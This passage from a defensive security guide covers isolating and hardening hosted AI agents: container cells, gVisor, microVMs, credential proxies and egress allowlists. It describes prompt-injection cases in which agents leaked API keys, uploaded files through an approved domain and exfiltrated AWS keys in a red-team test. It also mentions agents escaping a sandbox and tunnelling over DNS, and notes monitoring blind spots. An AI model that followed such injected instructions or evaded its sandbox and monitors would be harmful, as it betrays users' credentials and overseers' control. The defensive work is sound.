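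For larger installations, Lin (2026) announced a separate control plane in *OpenClaw Enterprise*. This is software that creates and supervises many agents for an organisation, and it supports several tenants with hard boundaries between them. The project began at OpenAI, and the OpenClaw Foundation now develops it with Red Hat and NVIDIA. In September Lin considered it ready for internal pilots, with version 1.0 due later in the year. Keeping tenants separate is easier in a pilot inside one company than across 20 unrelated businesses.

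The cell design doesn't depend on either product. The family developer built a version with one ordinary Docker configuration file and about a dozen lines per user, after rejecting a custom management layer as too much engineering for a small group.

### NanoClaw's container per session

NanoClaw, another agent framework that teams run on their own machines, starts a container for each active session when a message or scheduled task arrives and removes it when the session goes idle. Removing the container kills any malicious process in it and loses almost nothing, because the conversation and working files are in folders on the host.

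A hijacked agent can save malicious instructions that outlast its container. Sessions in the same group of agents share a folder for memory, standing instructions and working files. The agent can write to this folder, and the next container reads what it saved there. NanoClaw makes the framework's code and the container's configuration read-only, so the agent cannot grant itself access to more folders.

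Like fleet, NanoClaw drops all Linux capabilities and blocks new privileges. It allows 2,048 processes by default and doesn't limit memory or processor time unless the operator sets a limit, so one busy session can starve the others more easily than under fleet's defaults.

NanoClaw also keeps API keys out of the container. A vault on the host adds them to the agent's outgoing requests, so a hijacked agent can misuse the keys while it is running but cannot copy them. In an OpenClaw cell with sandboxing off, the agent's commands run in the same container as the client's credentials. The cell protects the other 19 clients but does little for the client whose agent was hijacked.

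However, every NanoClaw session in an installation depends on one host process, which starts the containers, writes their settings and passes messages in and out. A malicious package in that process could reach every client. OpenClaw's cells don't share a process that handles their messages, although the fleet tool and Docker can control them all.

The agency could combine the two protections by running a separate NanoClaw installation for each client, ideally on a separate machine or account. Adding sandboxes to OpenClaw cells is more awkward. A cell cannot create a Docker sandbox because fleet gives it no access to Docker's control socket. The agency would instead need a sandbox on another machine, which OpenClaw can use over SSH.

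### Where cells come from, and how much to share

Programmers borrowed the bulkhead from shipbuilding well before anyone ran agents. O'Reilly's *Bulkheads*, an excerpt from the book *Release It!*, describes separate servers as the most common form, since a hardware fault in one of four independent servers cannot affect the other three. Microsoft's *Bulkhead pattern* treats "cell-based architecture" as another name for the idea. AWS's 2023 guide to cells advises dividing the work by a key that follows its natural divisions, so that cells seldom depend on each other. For the agency that key is the client, because the bakery's stock records have nothing to do with the florist's.

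In the AWS design, a thin router sends each request to the right cell, and a control plane creates and removes cells and moves customers between them. Fleet does the control plane's job but has no router, so there is one fewer shared component that an attacker could use to reach every client.

When hostile emails hijack agents, cells shrink the harm from each email without adding more emails, because their number depends on how many clients there are and hardly at all on how the agency hosts them. This is a stronger reason to use cells than the one AWS gives for failures in general. AWS's *Why use a cell-based architecture?* considers the objection that a system with $n$ cells might have $n$ times as many failures, each with $1/n$ of the impact, which would leave the total unchanged. It answers that smaller cells are easier to test and quicker to repair, so they fail less often and for less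 time.

Suppose each of the 20 clients has an independent 2% chance a year (an invented figure) of receiving an email that takes over its agent. If they all share a single container, any one of these emails exposes all 20. The chance of at least one is $1 - 0.98^{20}$, or about 33%, so the expected number of clients exposed is 6.6 a year. With a container for each client, it is $20 \times 0.02 = 0.4$. The single container exposes more than 16 times as many clients on average, and the ratio approaches 20 as the probability shrinks.

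Teams can separate some parts of a system by client and share the rest. Cloud architects call the fully shared arrangement a pool and the fully separate one a silo. AWS's *The bridge model* describes a mixture, such as clients sharing web servers while each has its own application servers. At the fully separate end, Microsoft describes keeping each client's data on its own physical infrastructure. Separate systems cost more because each needs enough capacity for its own busiest hour, and according to Microsoft they suit a few clients well but become harder to manage as the number grows. As a compromise, AWS suggests giving busy clients their own systems and grouping the quieter ones together.

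Traffic is a poor basis for grouping the agency's clients. If five low-traffic clients shared a cell, a poisoned email to any one of them would expose all five. A small accountancy practice may also send little traffic but hold more sensitive records than a busy shop. With only twenty clients, the agency can fully separate everything that holds client data or credentials.

Sharing a read-only file that contains neither, such as the downloaded image, adds little risk, provided the agency controls when it changes. A shared model gateway is harder to justify. It costs less to run than 20 copies, but it receives every client's prompts and holds the agency's provider keys. A LiteLLM release like the one in October would affect all 20 clients, however well the agency had separated their containers.

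### What still reaches all 20 clients

When the agency ran one container, every compromise in this table could reach all 20 clients. The middle column applies if each client has a cell with its own credentials.

| What the attacker controls | Clients reached | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A poisoned email or file at one client | 1 | The agent that reads it can reach only that client's data and accounts |
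| A skill in one cell | 1 | Its scripts and instructions act with that cell's access |
| A skill in every cell | All 20 | Each copy acts on its own client |
| A malicious package release | Every cell whose image the agency rebuilt while the release was live | The code arrives with the rebuild |
| The image that all cells use | All 20, or those the agency has updated so far | The code sits beneath everything in the cell |
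| A remote MCP server that all the agents call | All 20 | It receives what every agent sends and can return hostile text to each |
| The shared model gateway or model account | All 20 | A hijacked gateway exposes every prompt, and a suspended account stops every agent |
| The host, or a login that administers Docker on it | All 20 | An administrator can open every cell and read its folders and settings |
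| The operator's laptop | All 20 | It holds the keys for deploying to the host |
| Backup archives in one place | All 20 | Each archive includes a client's saved logins |

OpenClaw's *Multi-tenant hosting* says that cells protect clients from one another but not from a compromised host, so every client has to trust the host and whoever runs it. An attacker who escapes from a container gains the same access as an administrator, and the difficulty of escaping depends on the kernel the containers share. For clients who do not trust the same operator, OpenClaw's maintainers recommend separate machines with separate administrators. A small agency can't offer this while the same two or three people run everything.

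The laptop is probably the easiest of these to overlook because it isn't part of the hosted system, but the Tensorlake malware ran on this kind of machine. The agency could deploy from a machine used only for deployment and keep the key off everyone's everyday laptops.

A shared model account causes less harm if each cell has its own key and spending limit, as the family developer arranged for some users. The operator can then revoke a key stolen from the bakery without cutting off the florist. But all 20 clients still lose access to the model if the vendor suspends the account.

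### The same code in every cell

Critics can argue that the 20 cells give false comfort because they all run the same software, so a malicious release installed in all of them at once does as much harm as it did in the single container. KernelTalks, a cloud engineering blog, warns that a team that builds cells but skips careful deployment has "an expensive way to still take a full outage".

AWS's *Cell deployment* recommends updating one cell or a few at a time and rolling back at the first sign of trouble. If the agency updated two cells and learned that the release was malicious before updating the other 18, the expected loss from a package with a 1% yearly chance of compromise would fall from 0.2 clients a year to 0.02. Rolling back would not recover the credentials the malware had already copied from those two. AWS also acknowledges that running many copies is very complex and advises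 automating deployment from the beginning.

The tools described here make it easy to get this wrong. Fleet follows the "latest" label by default, and that kind of label delivered the poisoned LiteLLM image in October. The family developer's update procedure uses two commands to download the newest image and restart every user's container. But Fleet updates cells individually and accepts an image's cryptographic hash in place of a label, so the agency can decide when each client moves to a new version.

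Identical code matters less when the attack comes through a client's data. An email that hijacks one agent can probably hijack all 20, but the attacker has to get it to 20 mailboxes. That may not be difficult if the agency lists its clients on its website, and then the 2% chances in the earlier calculation are not independent. Even so, each successful email gives the attacker only one client's keys, provided each client has different keys.

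The agency has to check that last condition itself, because fleet separates the files but cannot detect which accounts the credentials inside them open. If the agency uses one support login for all 20 web shops and copies it into every cell, whoever hijacks the bakery's agent can enter the other 19 shops without escaping from a container. KernelTalks describes each dependency between cells as a small crack in the boundary, and a shared login is a dependency that would not appear in a diagram of the containers. The agency can find such logins by listing every credential in each cell and looking for any that appears in more than one cell or opens more than one client's account.

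## How strong containers, gVisor and virtual machines are, and what they slow down

The agency's 20 cells run on one server, so an attacker who gets out of any of them can reach all 20 clients. Suppose, as before, that each client has a 2% yearly chance of receiving an email that takes over its agent, and that one hijacker in 20 then escapes to the host. The expected number of exposed clients rises from 0.4 a year if no hijacker escapes to about 0.77. If every hijacker escaped, it would return to 6.6, the same as with a single shared container. An escape doesn't require a human attacker, as Anthropic has seen its own models get out of a sandbox to finish a task.

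The chance of escape depends on what separates a cell from the host. To open a file or send network traffic, a program must make a request, called a system call, to the operating system's kernel, which has full control of the machine. Containers, gVisor and virtual machines differ mainly in which kernel handles these calls.

### Ordinary containers

All ordinary containers on a machine share the host's kernel, which handles their system calls. To escape a container, an attacker needs one exploitable flaw in that kernel or in the program that sets up the container.

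On Linux, the program that runs containers is usually runc, the default beneath Docker, Podman and Kubernetes. Sarai's *runc container breakouts via procfs writes* (2025) announced three flaws in runc, each of which could give an attacker control of the host. All three required the victim to start a container or build an image from a malicious recipe, so the danger came from poisoned images, not from an email to an agent that was already running. Versions 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3 fix the flaws. Sarai also recommends running containers without administrator rights on the host. CNCF's *runc container breakout vulnerabilities a technical overview* (2025) explains that an attacker who escapes a container on a Kubernetes machine may control everything else running there, but that teams running only vetted images face much less risk.

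Several kernel flaws disclosed in 2026 are more dangerous for the agency because a hijacked agent could use them from inside a running cell. One, GhostLock, had been in every mainstream Linux distribution since 2011. According to ITPro's *Cyber researchers sound alarm over a 15-year-old Linux kernel flaw*, an attacker with no special privileges can use it to escape a container and control the host within seconds, and the researchers' exploit worked 97% of the time. Fleet's hardening would not help because the attack needs none of the powers that fleet removes. Linux 7.1 fixes the flaw, but several long-supported releases were still unpatched in early July.

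A working exploit for another flaw, Copy Fail, became public before many distributions had a patch. Docker says that the bug dates to kernels from about 2017 and that Docker Engine 29.4.3 or later protects a host even if its kernel is unpatched. AWS (2026) had to update seven versions of the Amazon Linux kernel.

A container's strength depends heavily on how quickly the agency patches its kernel, because an attacker needs only one kernel flaw that works. Patching usually requires a reboot, which stops all 20 cells for a few minutes. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* reports that the security company Depthfirst had counted 5,976 Linux kernel vulnerabilities published in 2026 by the time of its report, and concluded that containers are no longer a security boundary. The count overstates the danger, because many kernel flaws give no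 way out of a container and hardening stops some that do. For example, the article describes a flaw that requires the power to administer the network, which fleet's cells lack.

### gVisor

gVisor, an open-source sandbox from Google, puts a second kernel between the container and the host. This kernel, called Sentry, runs as an ordinary program. It intercepts the container's system calls, carries out most of the work itself and asks the host for a limited set of operations. An attacker has to find a flaw in Sentry and then another in the part of the host kernel that Sentry can still reach. If a hijacked agent tried GhostLock inside gVisor, its system calls would go to Sentry, which does not contain the flawed code.

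An attacker who becomes administrator (root) inside a gVisor sandbox gains little. In *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, a demonstration on gVisor's own blog, Perot and Chen (2026) ran an agent's container as root because root in gVisor does not have administrator power over the host.

### MicroVMs

A microVM is a small virtual machine that starts its own kernel. The processor's virtualization hardware keeps its memory separate from the host's, and a program on the host, the virtual machine monitor, supplies its virtual disk and network card. An attacker who used GhostLock inside a microVM would control only that client's kernel. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) explains that the attacker would have to escape the monitor to go further. AWS Lambda and Fargate run on a monitor called Firecracker, as do the agent sandboxes that E2B and Vercel rent out.

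Researchers found two other ways out in 2026, both through flaws in the host's kernel. SC Media's *Linux bug dormant for 16 years can cause a VM escape* describes Januscape, a flaw in KVM, the kernel's built-in support for virtual machines. Most installations don't run the faulty code unless they host one virtual machine inside another. Small teams may do this, because a rented cloud server is usually already a virtual machine.

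The second flaw, PwnEscape, is in the host kernel's networking code, which handles packets from guests, rather than in KVM. iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* reports that Paulos Yibelo used it in October to run code as root on the host. Yibelo had started Firecracker without its jailer, the wrapper that removes most of the monitor's privileges, so the demonstration does not show that an attacker could take over the host through a properly installed Firecracker. AWS said its own services were unaffected. Anyone else running such virtual machines has to patch the host kernel and reboot, since no change inside the guest can fix the flaw.

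Removing the network card would close that route. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) runs each agent job in a Firecracker microVM with no network card, where the only exits are channels that the host controls. However, the first version doesn't use Firecracker's jailer. Vercel, whose hacking challenge led to PwnEscape, warns that an agent with one overlooked network path doesn't need to escape its virtual machine.

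### Start-up, files, network and memory

In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026) timed a trivial command on a workstation with a six-core Ryzen 5 5500U processor and 8 GB of memory. Docker took about a quarter of a second, 44 times as long as their own sandbox, which restricts a process but leaves it on the host's kernel. They suggest using a microVM, not their sandbox, to separate hostile customers. They also list startup times of about 200 milliseconds for gVisor and 100 for Firecracker, but they did not measure either.

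Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Readie*, did measure gVisor, on a server with two 48-core EPYC processors and 1 TB of memory. They gave each sandbox 8 cores and 8 GB, and restored it from a snapshot, a saved copy of a running sandbox's memory. The time in seconds fitted

$$T = 0.32 + 0.0031\,S$$

where $S$ is the size of the snapshot in megabytes. A 32 MB snapshot holding four common data-analysis packages therefore takes about 0.42 seconds.

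Loading packages took much longer than creating the sandbox. Across 1,535 data-science scripts, installing each script's packages into a fresh sandbox took about 17 seconds on average. An image that already contained the packages cut this to just under 5 seconds, and a set of 33 shared snapshots cut it to 0.8 seconds. When sandboxes are slow, it therefore makes sense to check package installation before the isolation method. Shared snapshots carry the same risk as a shared image, though.

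After start-up, the slowdown depends on what the program does. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a healthcare company's agents on Kubernetes, reports that gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and slowed sequential file reads by 20 to 40%. Ordinary containers can also slow programs. In Wang and Zheng's test, with 50 programs sending 100,000 small requests to the Redis database, Redis handled 76% as many requests per second in Docker as without a container.

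*Airlock* (2026) tested OpenClaw in a confidential virtual machine, which also encrypts its memory so that the host cannot read it. The average local tool call took 1.28 seconds instead of 1.04, or 23% longer. Calls took 20% longer in memory-heavy tasks and 39% longer in network-heavy tasks, but no longer in disk-heavy tasks.

Virtual machines also use more memory than containers. Each microVM has its own kernel and its own cache of recently read files, while containers on the same server share one kernel and one cache. On a small server, memory may limit the number of clients before speed does.

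### Compatibility with build tools

gVisor reimplements the kernel, so some system calls may behave differently than software expects. Wang and Zheng consider this a real drawback for build tools. Perot and Chen show that compatibility has improved. They ran OpenClaw, two other agents, the Chrome browser and local language models inside gVisor on a Google cloud server with 96 virtual processors and eight graphics chips.

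They also built a container image from an untrusted project inside gVisor. This was a sensible precaution after the runc flaws, because a malicious recipe would then attack the sandbox and not the host. Running Docker inside gVisor required extra network permissions and a second gVisor configuration. In one setup of several cooperating containers, they also had to replace container names with fixed network addresses, because Docker Compose's name lookup did not work with gVisor's networking. An agency that moves its cells to gVisor should expect to spend some time on such problems.

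### When the slowdown matters

Agents spend most of their time waiting for the model. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) found that model calls took 71 to 98% of total run time across its benchmarks. The model generates each answer a piece at a time, and each step of a task needs another answer. In the healthcare deployment, a model call took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds, so adding a few milliseconds to a connection made no visible difference.

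Isolation lengthens a whole task by roughly the share of time spent on local work multiplied by the slowdown of that work. In the Airlock test, model calls took more than 70% of the time, so a 23% slowdown of the remaining work lengthened the task by less than 7%.

That estimate leaves out start-up time. *AgentCgroup* (2026) measured 144 coding tasks and found that starting the container and the agent took 31 to 48% of the total time, against 40 to 45% for the model and 13 to 24% for tools. Keeping the containers running between tasks would have removed most of the start-up time. Fleet's cells run continuously and avoid this delay, while NanoClaw has it whenever an idle session wakes up. However, keeping a container running also lets any malicious code in it continue to run.

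Many short tool calls can also make the overhead noticeable. *AgentLens* (2026) measured a median of 2.9 milliseconds for a text search and 40.7 for a Python call. If an agent ran 50 such searches and the team restored a fresh gVisor sandbox for each one in 0.32 seconds, start-up would take 16 seconds and the searches about 0.15 seconds. Fifty model calls at the healthcare deployment's speeds would take 25 to 150 seconds, so the sandboxes would lengthen the task by roughly a tenth to two-thirds. Using one sandbox for the whole session avoids nearly all of this start-up time.

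Tool calls already involve some delay from causes other than isolation. *TraceLab* (2026) examined 253,391 tool calls by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and found a median of 0.13 seconds of non-execution time per call. Altogether, this came to 77.8 of 418.1 hours. That total includes time spent waiting for people to approve commands, and a minority of very slow calls account for most of it, so it is weak evidence of how much isolation itself slows tool calls.

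File-heavy work is the other exception. In one of AgentCgroup's tasks, tools took 86% of the time, excluding start-up. If all of that were sequential reading under gVisor, at the 40% slowdown, the task would take about a third longer. The agency's email and stock tasks are unlikely to slow down this much, but an agent that compiles software might.

### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic uses a different boundary for each of three products. On claude.ai, the model's code runs on Anthropic's servers in a gVisor container whose files last only for the session. A hijacked agent can reach little, but the agent has no lasting workspace and cannot use the files on the customer's computer. Anthropic's main concern there, like the agency's, is to protect its servers and keep customers apart.

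Claude Code runs on a developer's own machine, where it needs the developer's files and tools. Anthropic restricts it with controls built into the operating system, through Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. The agent can read files, write only inside its workspace and use the network only with permission. The sandbox adds little delay and has cut permission prompts by 84%. But a process outside the sandbox decides whether the restrictions apply to each command, so a command can run without them if an injected instruction is persuasive or a tired user approves the request. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws that let a project's files run code before the user had agreed to trust the project.

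Cowork is for office workers, whom Anthropic doesn't expect to judge shell commands. It uses a full virtual machine on the user's computer, with access to the folder the user has chosen and little else. At first the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so when the machine failed to start, the product was useless and the agent couldn't help find the fault. Anthropic then moved the agent's main loop outside but kept running code inside. It considers the loss of security small because the virtual machine still limits which files and network addresses that code can reach.

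Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine. They were hard to audit there, they broke when the machine's software changed, and some needed to connect to programs on the user's computer, such as databases. These servers now run like any other installed software, so a malicious release of one would run outside the virtual machine, much as the malicious Tensorlake kit ran outside Tensorlake's sandboxes.

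The standard isolation software held up across all three products, and the failures were in parts Anthropic had built itself. A small agency has even less reason than Anthropic to write its own sandbox.

### What isolation hides from security monitoring

Companies often install endpoint detection software, which monitors the processes and files on each computer for signs of an attack. When Anthropic's customers used this software with Cowork, it detected the virtual machine as a single process and could not monitor the activity inside. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but concedes that the logs do not replace live monitoring.

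The agency would face the same problem if it moved its cells into microVMs. Monitoring software on the host can detect a process searching for credentials, as the LiteLLM malware did, inside an ordinary container but not inside a microVM. Software inside each microVM could detect the search, but an attacker who controls that microVM can turn the software off.

Records of what crosses the boundary are harder to tamper with. Tracekit Box uses a key the agent cannot reach to sign a record of each connection, each use of a secret and each file change that leaves the virtual machine. It doesn't record activity that stays inside the virtual machine. Record-keeping can take little time. In Airlock's most file-intensive run, with 236,000 file requests, the system's ledger of the agent's activity took 0.16 seconds.

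### Matching the boundary to the data and the code

If a bakery and an accountancy practice share a server, an attacker who escapes from the bakery's cell can read the accounts. The agency should therefore choose each cell's boundary based on the most hostile code that could run in it and the most sensitive data anywhere on the same host. There are no measured escape rates, so the table applies this rule using judgement, based on how the boundaries work and the flaws described above.

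| Code that could run in the cell | Ordinary business data on the host | Highly sensitive records on the host |
|---|---|---|
| Only code the agency has vetted, with no shell for the agent | Hardened container | gVisor |
| Shell commands from a model that reads outsiders' text | gVisor | MicroVM |
| Packages, builds or scripts from strangers | MicroVM, or gVisor where microVMs cannot run | A separate server for the sensitive client |

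An agent that reads customer email and has a shell belongs in the second row, however harmless its job, because of prompt injection. All 20 of the agency's cells fit this description. The simplest arrangement is probably to put the accountancy practice on its own small rented server, where the cloud company's virtual machine provides the boundary, and to run the other 19 cells under gVisor on a host that the agency patches promptly. Before switching, the agency should test that fleet works with gVisor and that clients' tasks still finish in reasonable time.

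## Keeping credentials and outbound traffic out of a compromised agent's reach

gVisor makes it harder for an attacker to get out of the bakery's cell, but the attacker may only want a few lines of text inside it. The cell holds the keys to the bakery's mailbox, customer database and web shop. Malicious code that reads a key can send it to the attacker, who can use it from any computer, even after the agency has destroyed the cell. As van den Hoven (2026), in *The Risks of Unprotected Agents and How to Mitigate Them*, points out, a token copied out of a locked-down container is just as stolen as one copied from an unprotected machine.

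Teams usually pass keys to an agent as environment variables, which the agent and every program it starts can read. Van den Hoven describes research from April 2026 in which a malicious title on a proposed code change made automated agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub post their own API keys as public comments. The attack didn't have to escape a sandbox.

### How a credential proxy handles a request

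A credential proxy is a service outside the agent's container that holds the keys and adds them to approved requests. Tracekit Box, Ghosh's system for running agents in microVMs without a network card, includes one. If the bakery's agent ran there and wanted to look up an order in the web shop, the request would go through these steps:

1. The agent sends the request with a placeholder where the key should be. The placeholder is a label followed by 32 hexadecimal digits, and ordinary software accepts it as a key.
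2. The proxy identifies the client. Each microVM has its own proxy, so the connection itself shows where the request came from.
3. The proxy checks the destination. The operator has tied the key to exact host names and to one field of the request, and the proxy accepts no others.
4. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key and forwards the request.
5. The proxy deletes any copy of the key from the shop's reply, in case the shop repeats it, and passes the rest to the agent.
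6. The proxy logs the key's name and the destination, but never the key itself.

If the agent puts the placeholder in another field, the proxy blocks the request and logs the attempt. If a thief copies the placeholder, no shop will accept it.

NanoClaw's vault works similarly and can set separate policies and rate limits for each agent. If the agency ran one proxy for all 20 cells, every cell would need its own login to the proxy, and a mistake in checking those logins could let the bakery's agent use the florist's keys. Running one proxy per client avoids this and keeps all 60 credentials from being held in one process.

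The proxy has to read encrypted traffic to insert a key, so it presents its own certificate to the agent. Programs that accept only one particular certificate will refuse to connect. These proxies also handle only web traffic, so they can't add the password when the agency's agents connect to a customer database through the database's own protocol. The agency could instead have its agents reach the database through a small web service that offers only the queries they need.

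The proxy can also have bugs. Automated tests that fed malformed input to Tracekit Box found nine flaws, six of them in the proxy. The most serious could have sent a real key to another site while the approved site appeared in the log. Ghosh fixed all nine, but has not yet tested the system against a capable agent trying to escape. As with sandboxes, a small agency should use an existing proxy instead of writing its own.

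### What an attacker can still do through the proxy

Van den Hoven notes that a proxy hides a credential without reducing what the credential can do. A hijacked bakery agent can still ask the shop for every order and every customer, and the proxy will add the key each time, because the request comes from the right cell and goes to the right shop. But once the agency stops the cell, the attacker can no longer use the key, and the agency doesn't have to replace it.

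However, Cloudflare (2025) found that thieves with a stolen token copied the text of its customer-support cases in 3 minutes and 22 seconds, which is faster than any team can stop a cell. Limiting how much data the proxy lets through can slow the copying. Suppose the bakery has 30,000 customer records and its agent normally reads fewer than 100 an hour. If the proxy allowed 200 an hour, copying them all would take 150 hours, or about six days. The limit has to count records or bytes, because a limit on the number of requests would have let through the single bulk job the thieves used to copy Cloudflare's data.

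The agency can also ask each service for a key with fewer permissions. A key that can read orders and change stock levels, but not issue refunds or export the customer list, is less useful to a hijacker, whether or not a proxy hides it. Anthropic's engineers think a team can deploy an agent with read-only database access far more widely than one that can change live data.

### Separate, short-lived keys for each client

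Each client needs its own key for every service, so that revoking one client's key does not stop another client's agents. Anthropic's Cowork goes further by keeping the user's credentials in the computer's password store and giving the virtual machine a token with reduced permissions for one session. Revoking that token does not affect the user's own login.

Short credential lifetimes limit the damage when a thief gets a copy. If a token lasts one hour and the thief copies it at a random moment, it will work for another 30 minutes on average. A key that the agency replaces every week will work for another three and a half days on average, and a permanent key will work until somebody notices. After the 2025 theft, Cloudflare began replacing the secrets for its connected outside services every week. Weekly replacement would not have prevented the three-minute export, but it would have limited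 later visits.

Short-lived tokens usually come with a second credential, called a refresh token, that obtains the next one. A thief who takes both from the cell can keep renewing access, so the refresh token belongs in the proxy. Some services that small businesses use may offer only permanent keys. The agency should keep those in the proxy too and replace them on a schedule.

### Machines that can request new tokens

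The malware in Microsoft's Agent Framework also tried to request new cloud tokens from the machines it infected. Eric Paulsen of Coder, which sells development environments, told Help Net Security that a build system able to request tokens "is itself a credential". An attacker who controls the machine can request a new token each time the old one expires.

The agency's list of credentials should therefore include every machine that can request tokens and what each may request. An attacker who controls a build server that deploys to all 20 cells can reach all 20 clients, even if the server's disk holds no passwords. Paulsen recommends deleting the build environment after each job, which also removes any malware left in it, and making the credentials it uses expire within an hour. The agency could also run a separate deployment job for each client and allow each job to request a token only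 for that client's cell.

The cells may have the same ability. On the large clouds, programs request these tokens from a fixed internal address, the metadata service, which any process on the machine can usually contact. Tracekit Box refuses connections to this address even if the operator's settings allow them. The agency should block it in every cell, since answering email and correcting stock records don't require it.

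### What an egress allowlist stops

An egress allowlist limits where malicious code can send the data it reads. The LiteLLM malware of March uploaded data to a look-alike address, and the Agent Framework malware used webhook.site, a public service that receives web requests. If each cell could contact only its model vendor, mailbox, database and shop, both uploads would have failed. The logs would also have recorded the failed attempts, and somebody might have noticed them.

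The block on outbound traffic must sit outside the container, because malicious code can ignore a setting inside it. Keeping an allowlist accurate takes some work because people write it with domain names, while basic network filters use IP addresses, which large sites change often. The healthcare company in *Caging the Agents* lists this among its practical difficulties, along with agents needing temporary access to new destinations during development.

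A filter that checks only web connections can also miss name lookups. Before contacting a site, a program asks a DNS server for the site's numeric address, and the name it sends can carry data. If malware looks up a name that begins with a stolen password and ends in the attacker's domain, the attacker's server receives the password. Ghosh cites a case OpenAI reported in September 2026, in which a research agent in a training sandbox reached an outside chatbot through DNS, which the network filter didn't cover. In Tracekit Box, the host does all the lookups, and it looks up an unlisted name only after somebody approves it.

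### Data that left through an approved domain

Cowork's virtual machine could contact only approved addresses. These had to include Anthropic's API, because the product cannot work without the model. An outsider reported to Anthropic that this was enough to steal files. A malicious document in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and used the key to upload them through the API's file-storage function. The network proxy allowed the upload because it went to an approved address, and the files arrived in the attacker's account.

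Anthropic's engineers concluded that allowing a domain gives the agent access to every function the domain offers, which in this case included storing files in anyone's account. They had previously thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations.

Their fix was a second proxy, inside the virtual machine, that reads requests to the API and passes only those with the token issued to that machine. It also blocks request headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch outside addresses. Other teams can apply the same idea by deciding which account and functions the agent may use on each approved domain. A credential proxy can do part of this if it discards any key the agent supplies and inserts the client's own. Uploads then go to the client's account, where the attacker cannot read them.

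This does not help when the agent's job is to write to outsiders. The bakery's agent answers customer email, so its mail service has to deliver to strangers. A poisoned email could tell the agent to include the customer list in its reply. A rule that allows replies only to people who have written to the bakery would not stop this, because the attacker wrote first. The agency could refuse attachments, cap the length of replies and have a person approve any reply that mentions several customers. These limits would reduce how much data an attacker gets per email, but some could still leak.

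### A planted prompt that worked 24 times out of 25

Anthropic also tested what happens when the hostile instructions come from the user. In an authorised exercise in February 2026, one of its researchers emailed an employee what looked like a normal request from a colleague, with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt mixed routine set-up steps with instructions to read the file with the employee's AWS keys, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. The employee ran it. Anthropic then ran the same prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the keys 24 times.

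Because all 25 runs used one prompt, the result does not show how often such attacks succeed in general. Other attacks succeed much less often. On a prompt injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5 to 6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. Anthropic attributes the difference to its safeguards checking actions against what the user wants, since here the user had typed the instructions. Its engineers think only a network rule that blocked the upload or a file boundary that kept the keys out of reach would have reliably stopped the theft.

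The agency's clients could make the same mistake. If a bakery employee pastes a helpful-looking prompt from the internet into the agent's chat, the model is unlikely to refuse it. But if a proxy holds the keys and a short allowlist limits outbound traffic, the agent would have no keys to read and could not contact the attacker's server.

### Nine agents at a healthcare company

*Caging the Agents* describes one company's attempt to combine these defences. Some of its subsidiaries serve large hospital networks. The company ran nine OpenClaw agents, each on its own virtual machine in Google's cloud. The first machine image, from 3 February 2026, had no firewall and let agents contact any address.

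On 11 March an automated audit searched the nine machines and made four serious findings:

- One agent's shell start-up file contained 12 API keys, including a GitHub token and credentials for the model service.
- On the same machine, any local program could read the configuration file that held all the agent's credentials.
- A second machine had the same fault in its configuration file.
- A third machine had an AWS key in its start-up file.

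The company fixed all four that day. It backed up the start-up files before removing the keys from them. Saikat Maiti, the study's author, does not mention replacing the keys, so the backups may still contain working ones. Four medium-severity findings remained open. All were settings files in the agents' working folders, and at least one contained tokens. The other six machines had only minor problems or none.

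Machines that were supposed to be alike had also become different. Some ran version 20.0.0 of Node.js, the software that runs OpenClaw, and others ran 22.22.1. Some lacked security settings that the team had applied to others. An attacker can look for a neglected machine, so nine separate machines are safer than one only if somebody keeps checking all of them. The agency's 20 cells start from one image, which avoids some of these differences, but operators can still change individual cells by hand.

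The company's design has four layers. The first is gVisor. The second is a container beside each agent that holds the keys, adds them to requests, and limits the rate and size of requests. The third is a network policy that gives each kind of agent its own allowlist. Development agents, for example, may contact the model vendor, GitHub and a project tracker. The fourth works through the prompt, which gives the model five written rules for handling outside text. The framework marks that text as untrusted and attaches a trusted record of the sender and channel to every message. Maiti considers this the weakest layer because it depends on the model obeying.

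The allowlists have the same gap as Cowork's. They let operations agents contact Slack and Telegram, which accept messages for any account with a valid key. Unless another control rejects keys from outside the organization, a hijacked agent could send patient records to an attacker's Telegram bot through an approved domain.

Maiti presents the work as a 90-day deployment, but the dated steps cover only 36 days, from 3 February to 11 March. They also don't complete the full design, which Maiti calls the "current migration target".

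| Control | 3 February | 16 February | 9 March | Planned design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firewall | None | Blocks incoming connections except remote login | Also logs outgoing connections | Network policy for each agent |
| Credentials | In start-up files | In files only their owner can read | Unchanged | In a credential proxy |
| Outgoing traffic | Unrestricted | Unrestricted | Filter on name lookups | Allowlist for each agent |
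| Isolation within the machine | None | None | Separate user accounts | gVisor |
| Prompt protection | None | None | Five written rules | All of the fourth layer |

The February image was meant to move keys out of start-up files, but the audit, two days after the third image, still found keys there. An improved image does not remove keys from machines that are already running.

Maiti also says the design directly protects against nine of eleven cases from a two-week study in which Natalie Shapira and colleagues attacked OpenClaw agents. Maiti matched the cases to the four layers on paper and did not repeat the attacks. In one of the nine cases, agents helped each other solve a problem and there was no attack, so the matching supports protection against at most eight attacks.

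Maiti designed the system, runs a security company and is the study's only author. Maiti has little reason to invent exposed keys in the company's own fleet, so the account of the fleet's initial state is believable. The evidence that the four layers work together is much weaker, because the study reports no measurements of the complete system under attack.

The audit tool was an agent with a login to all nine machines, so anybody who hijacked it would have reached the whole fleet. The company logs the tool's actions where the tool cannot change them, which helps an investigation but doesn't prevent the damage. Maiti suggests using a scanner that isn't an agent, or separating the part that searches from the part that makes repairs. For the agency, an ordinary script would be enough, because finding keys in files and comparing settings between cells doesn't need a language model.

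### Tokens that an outside platform holds

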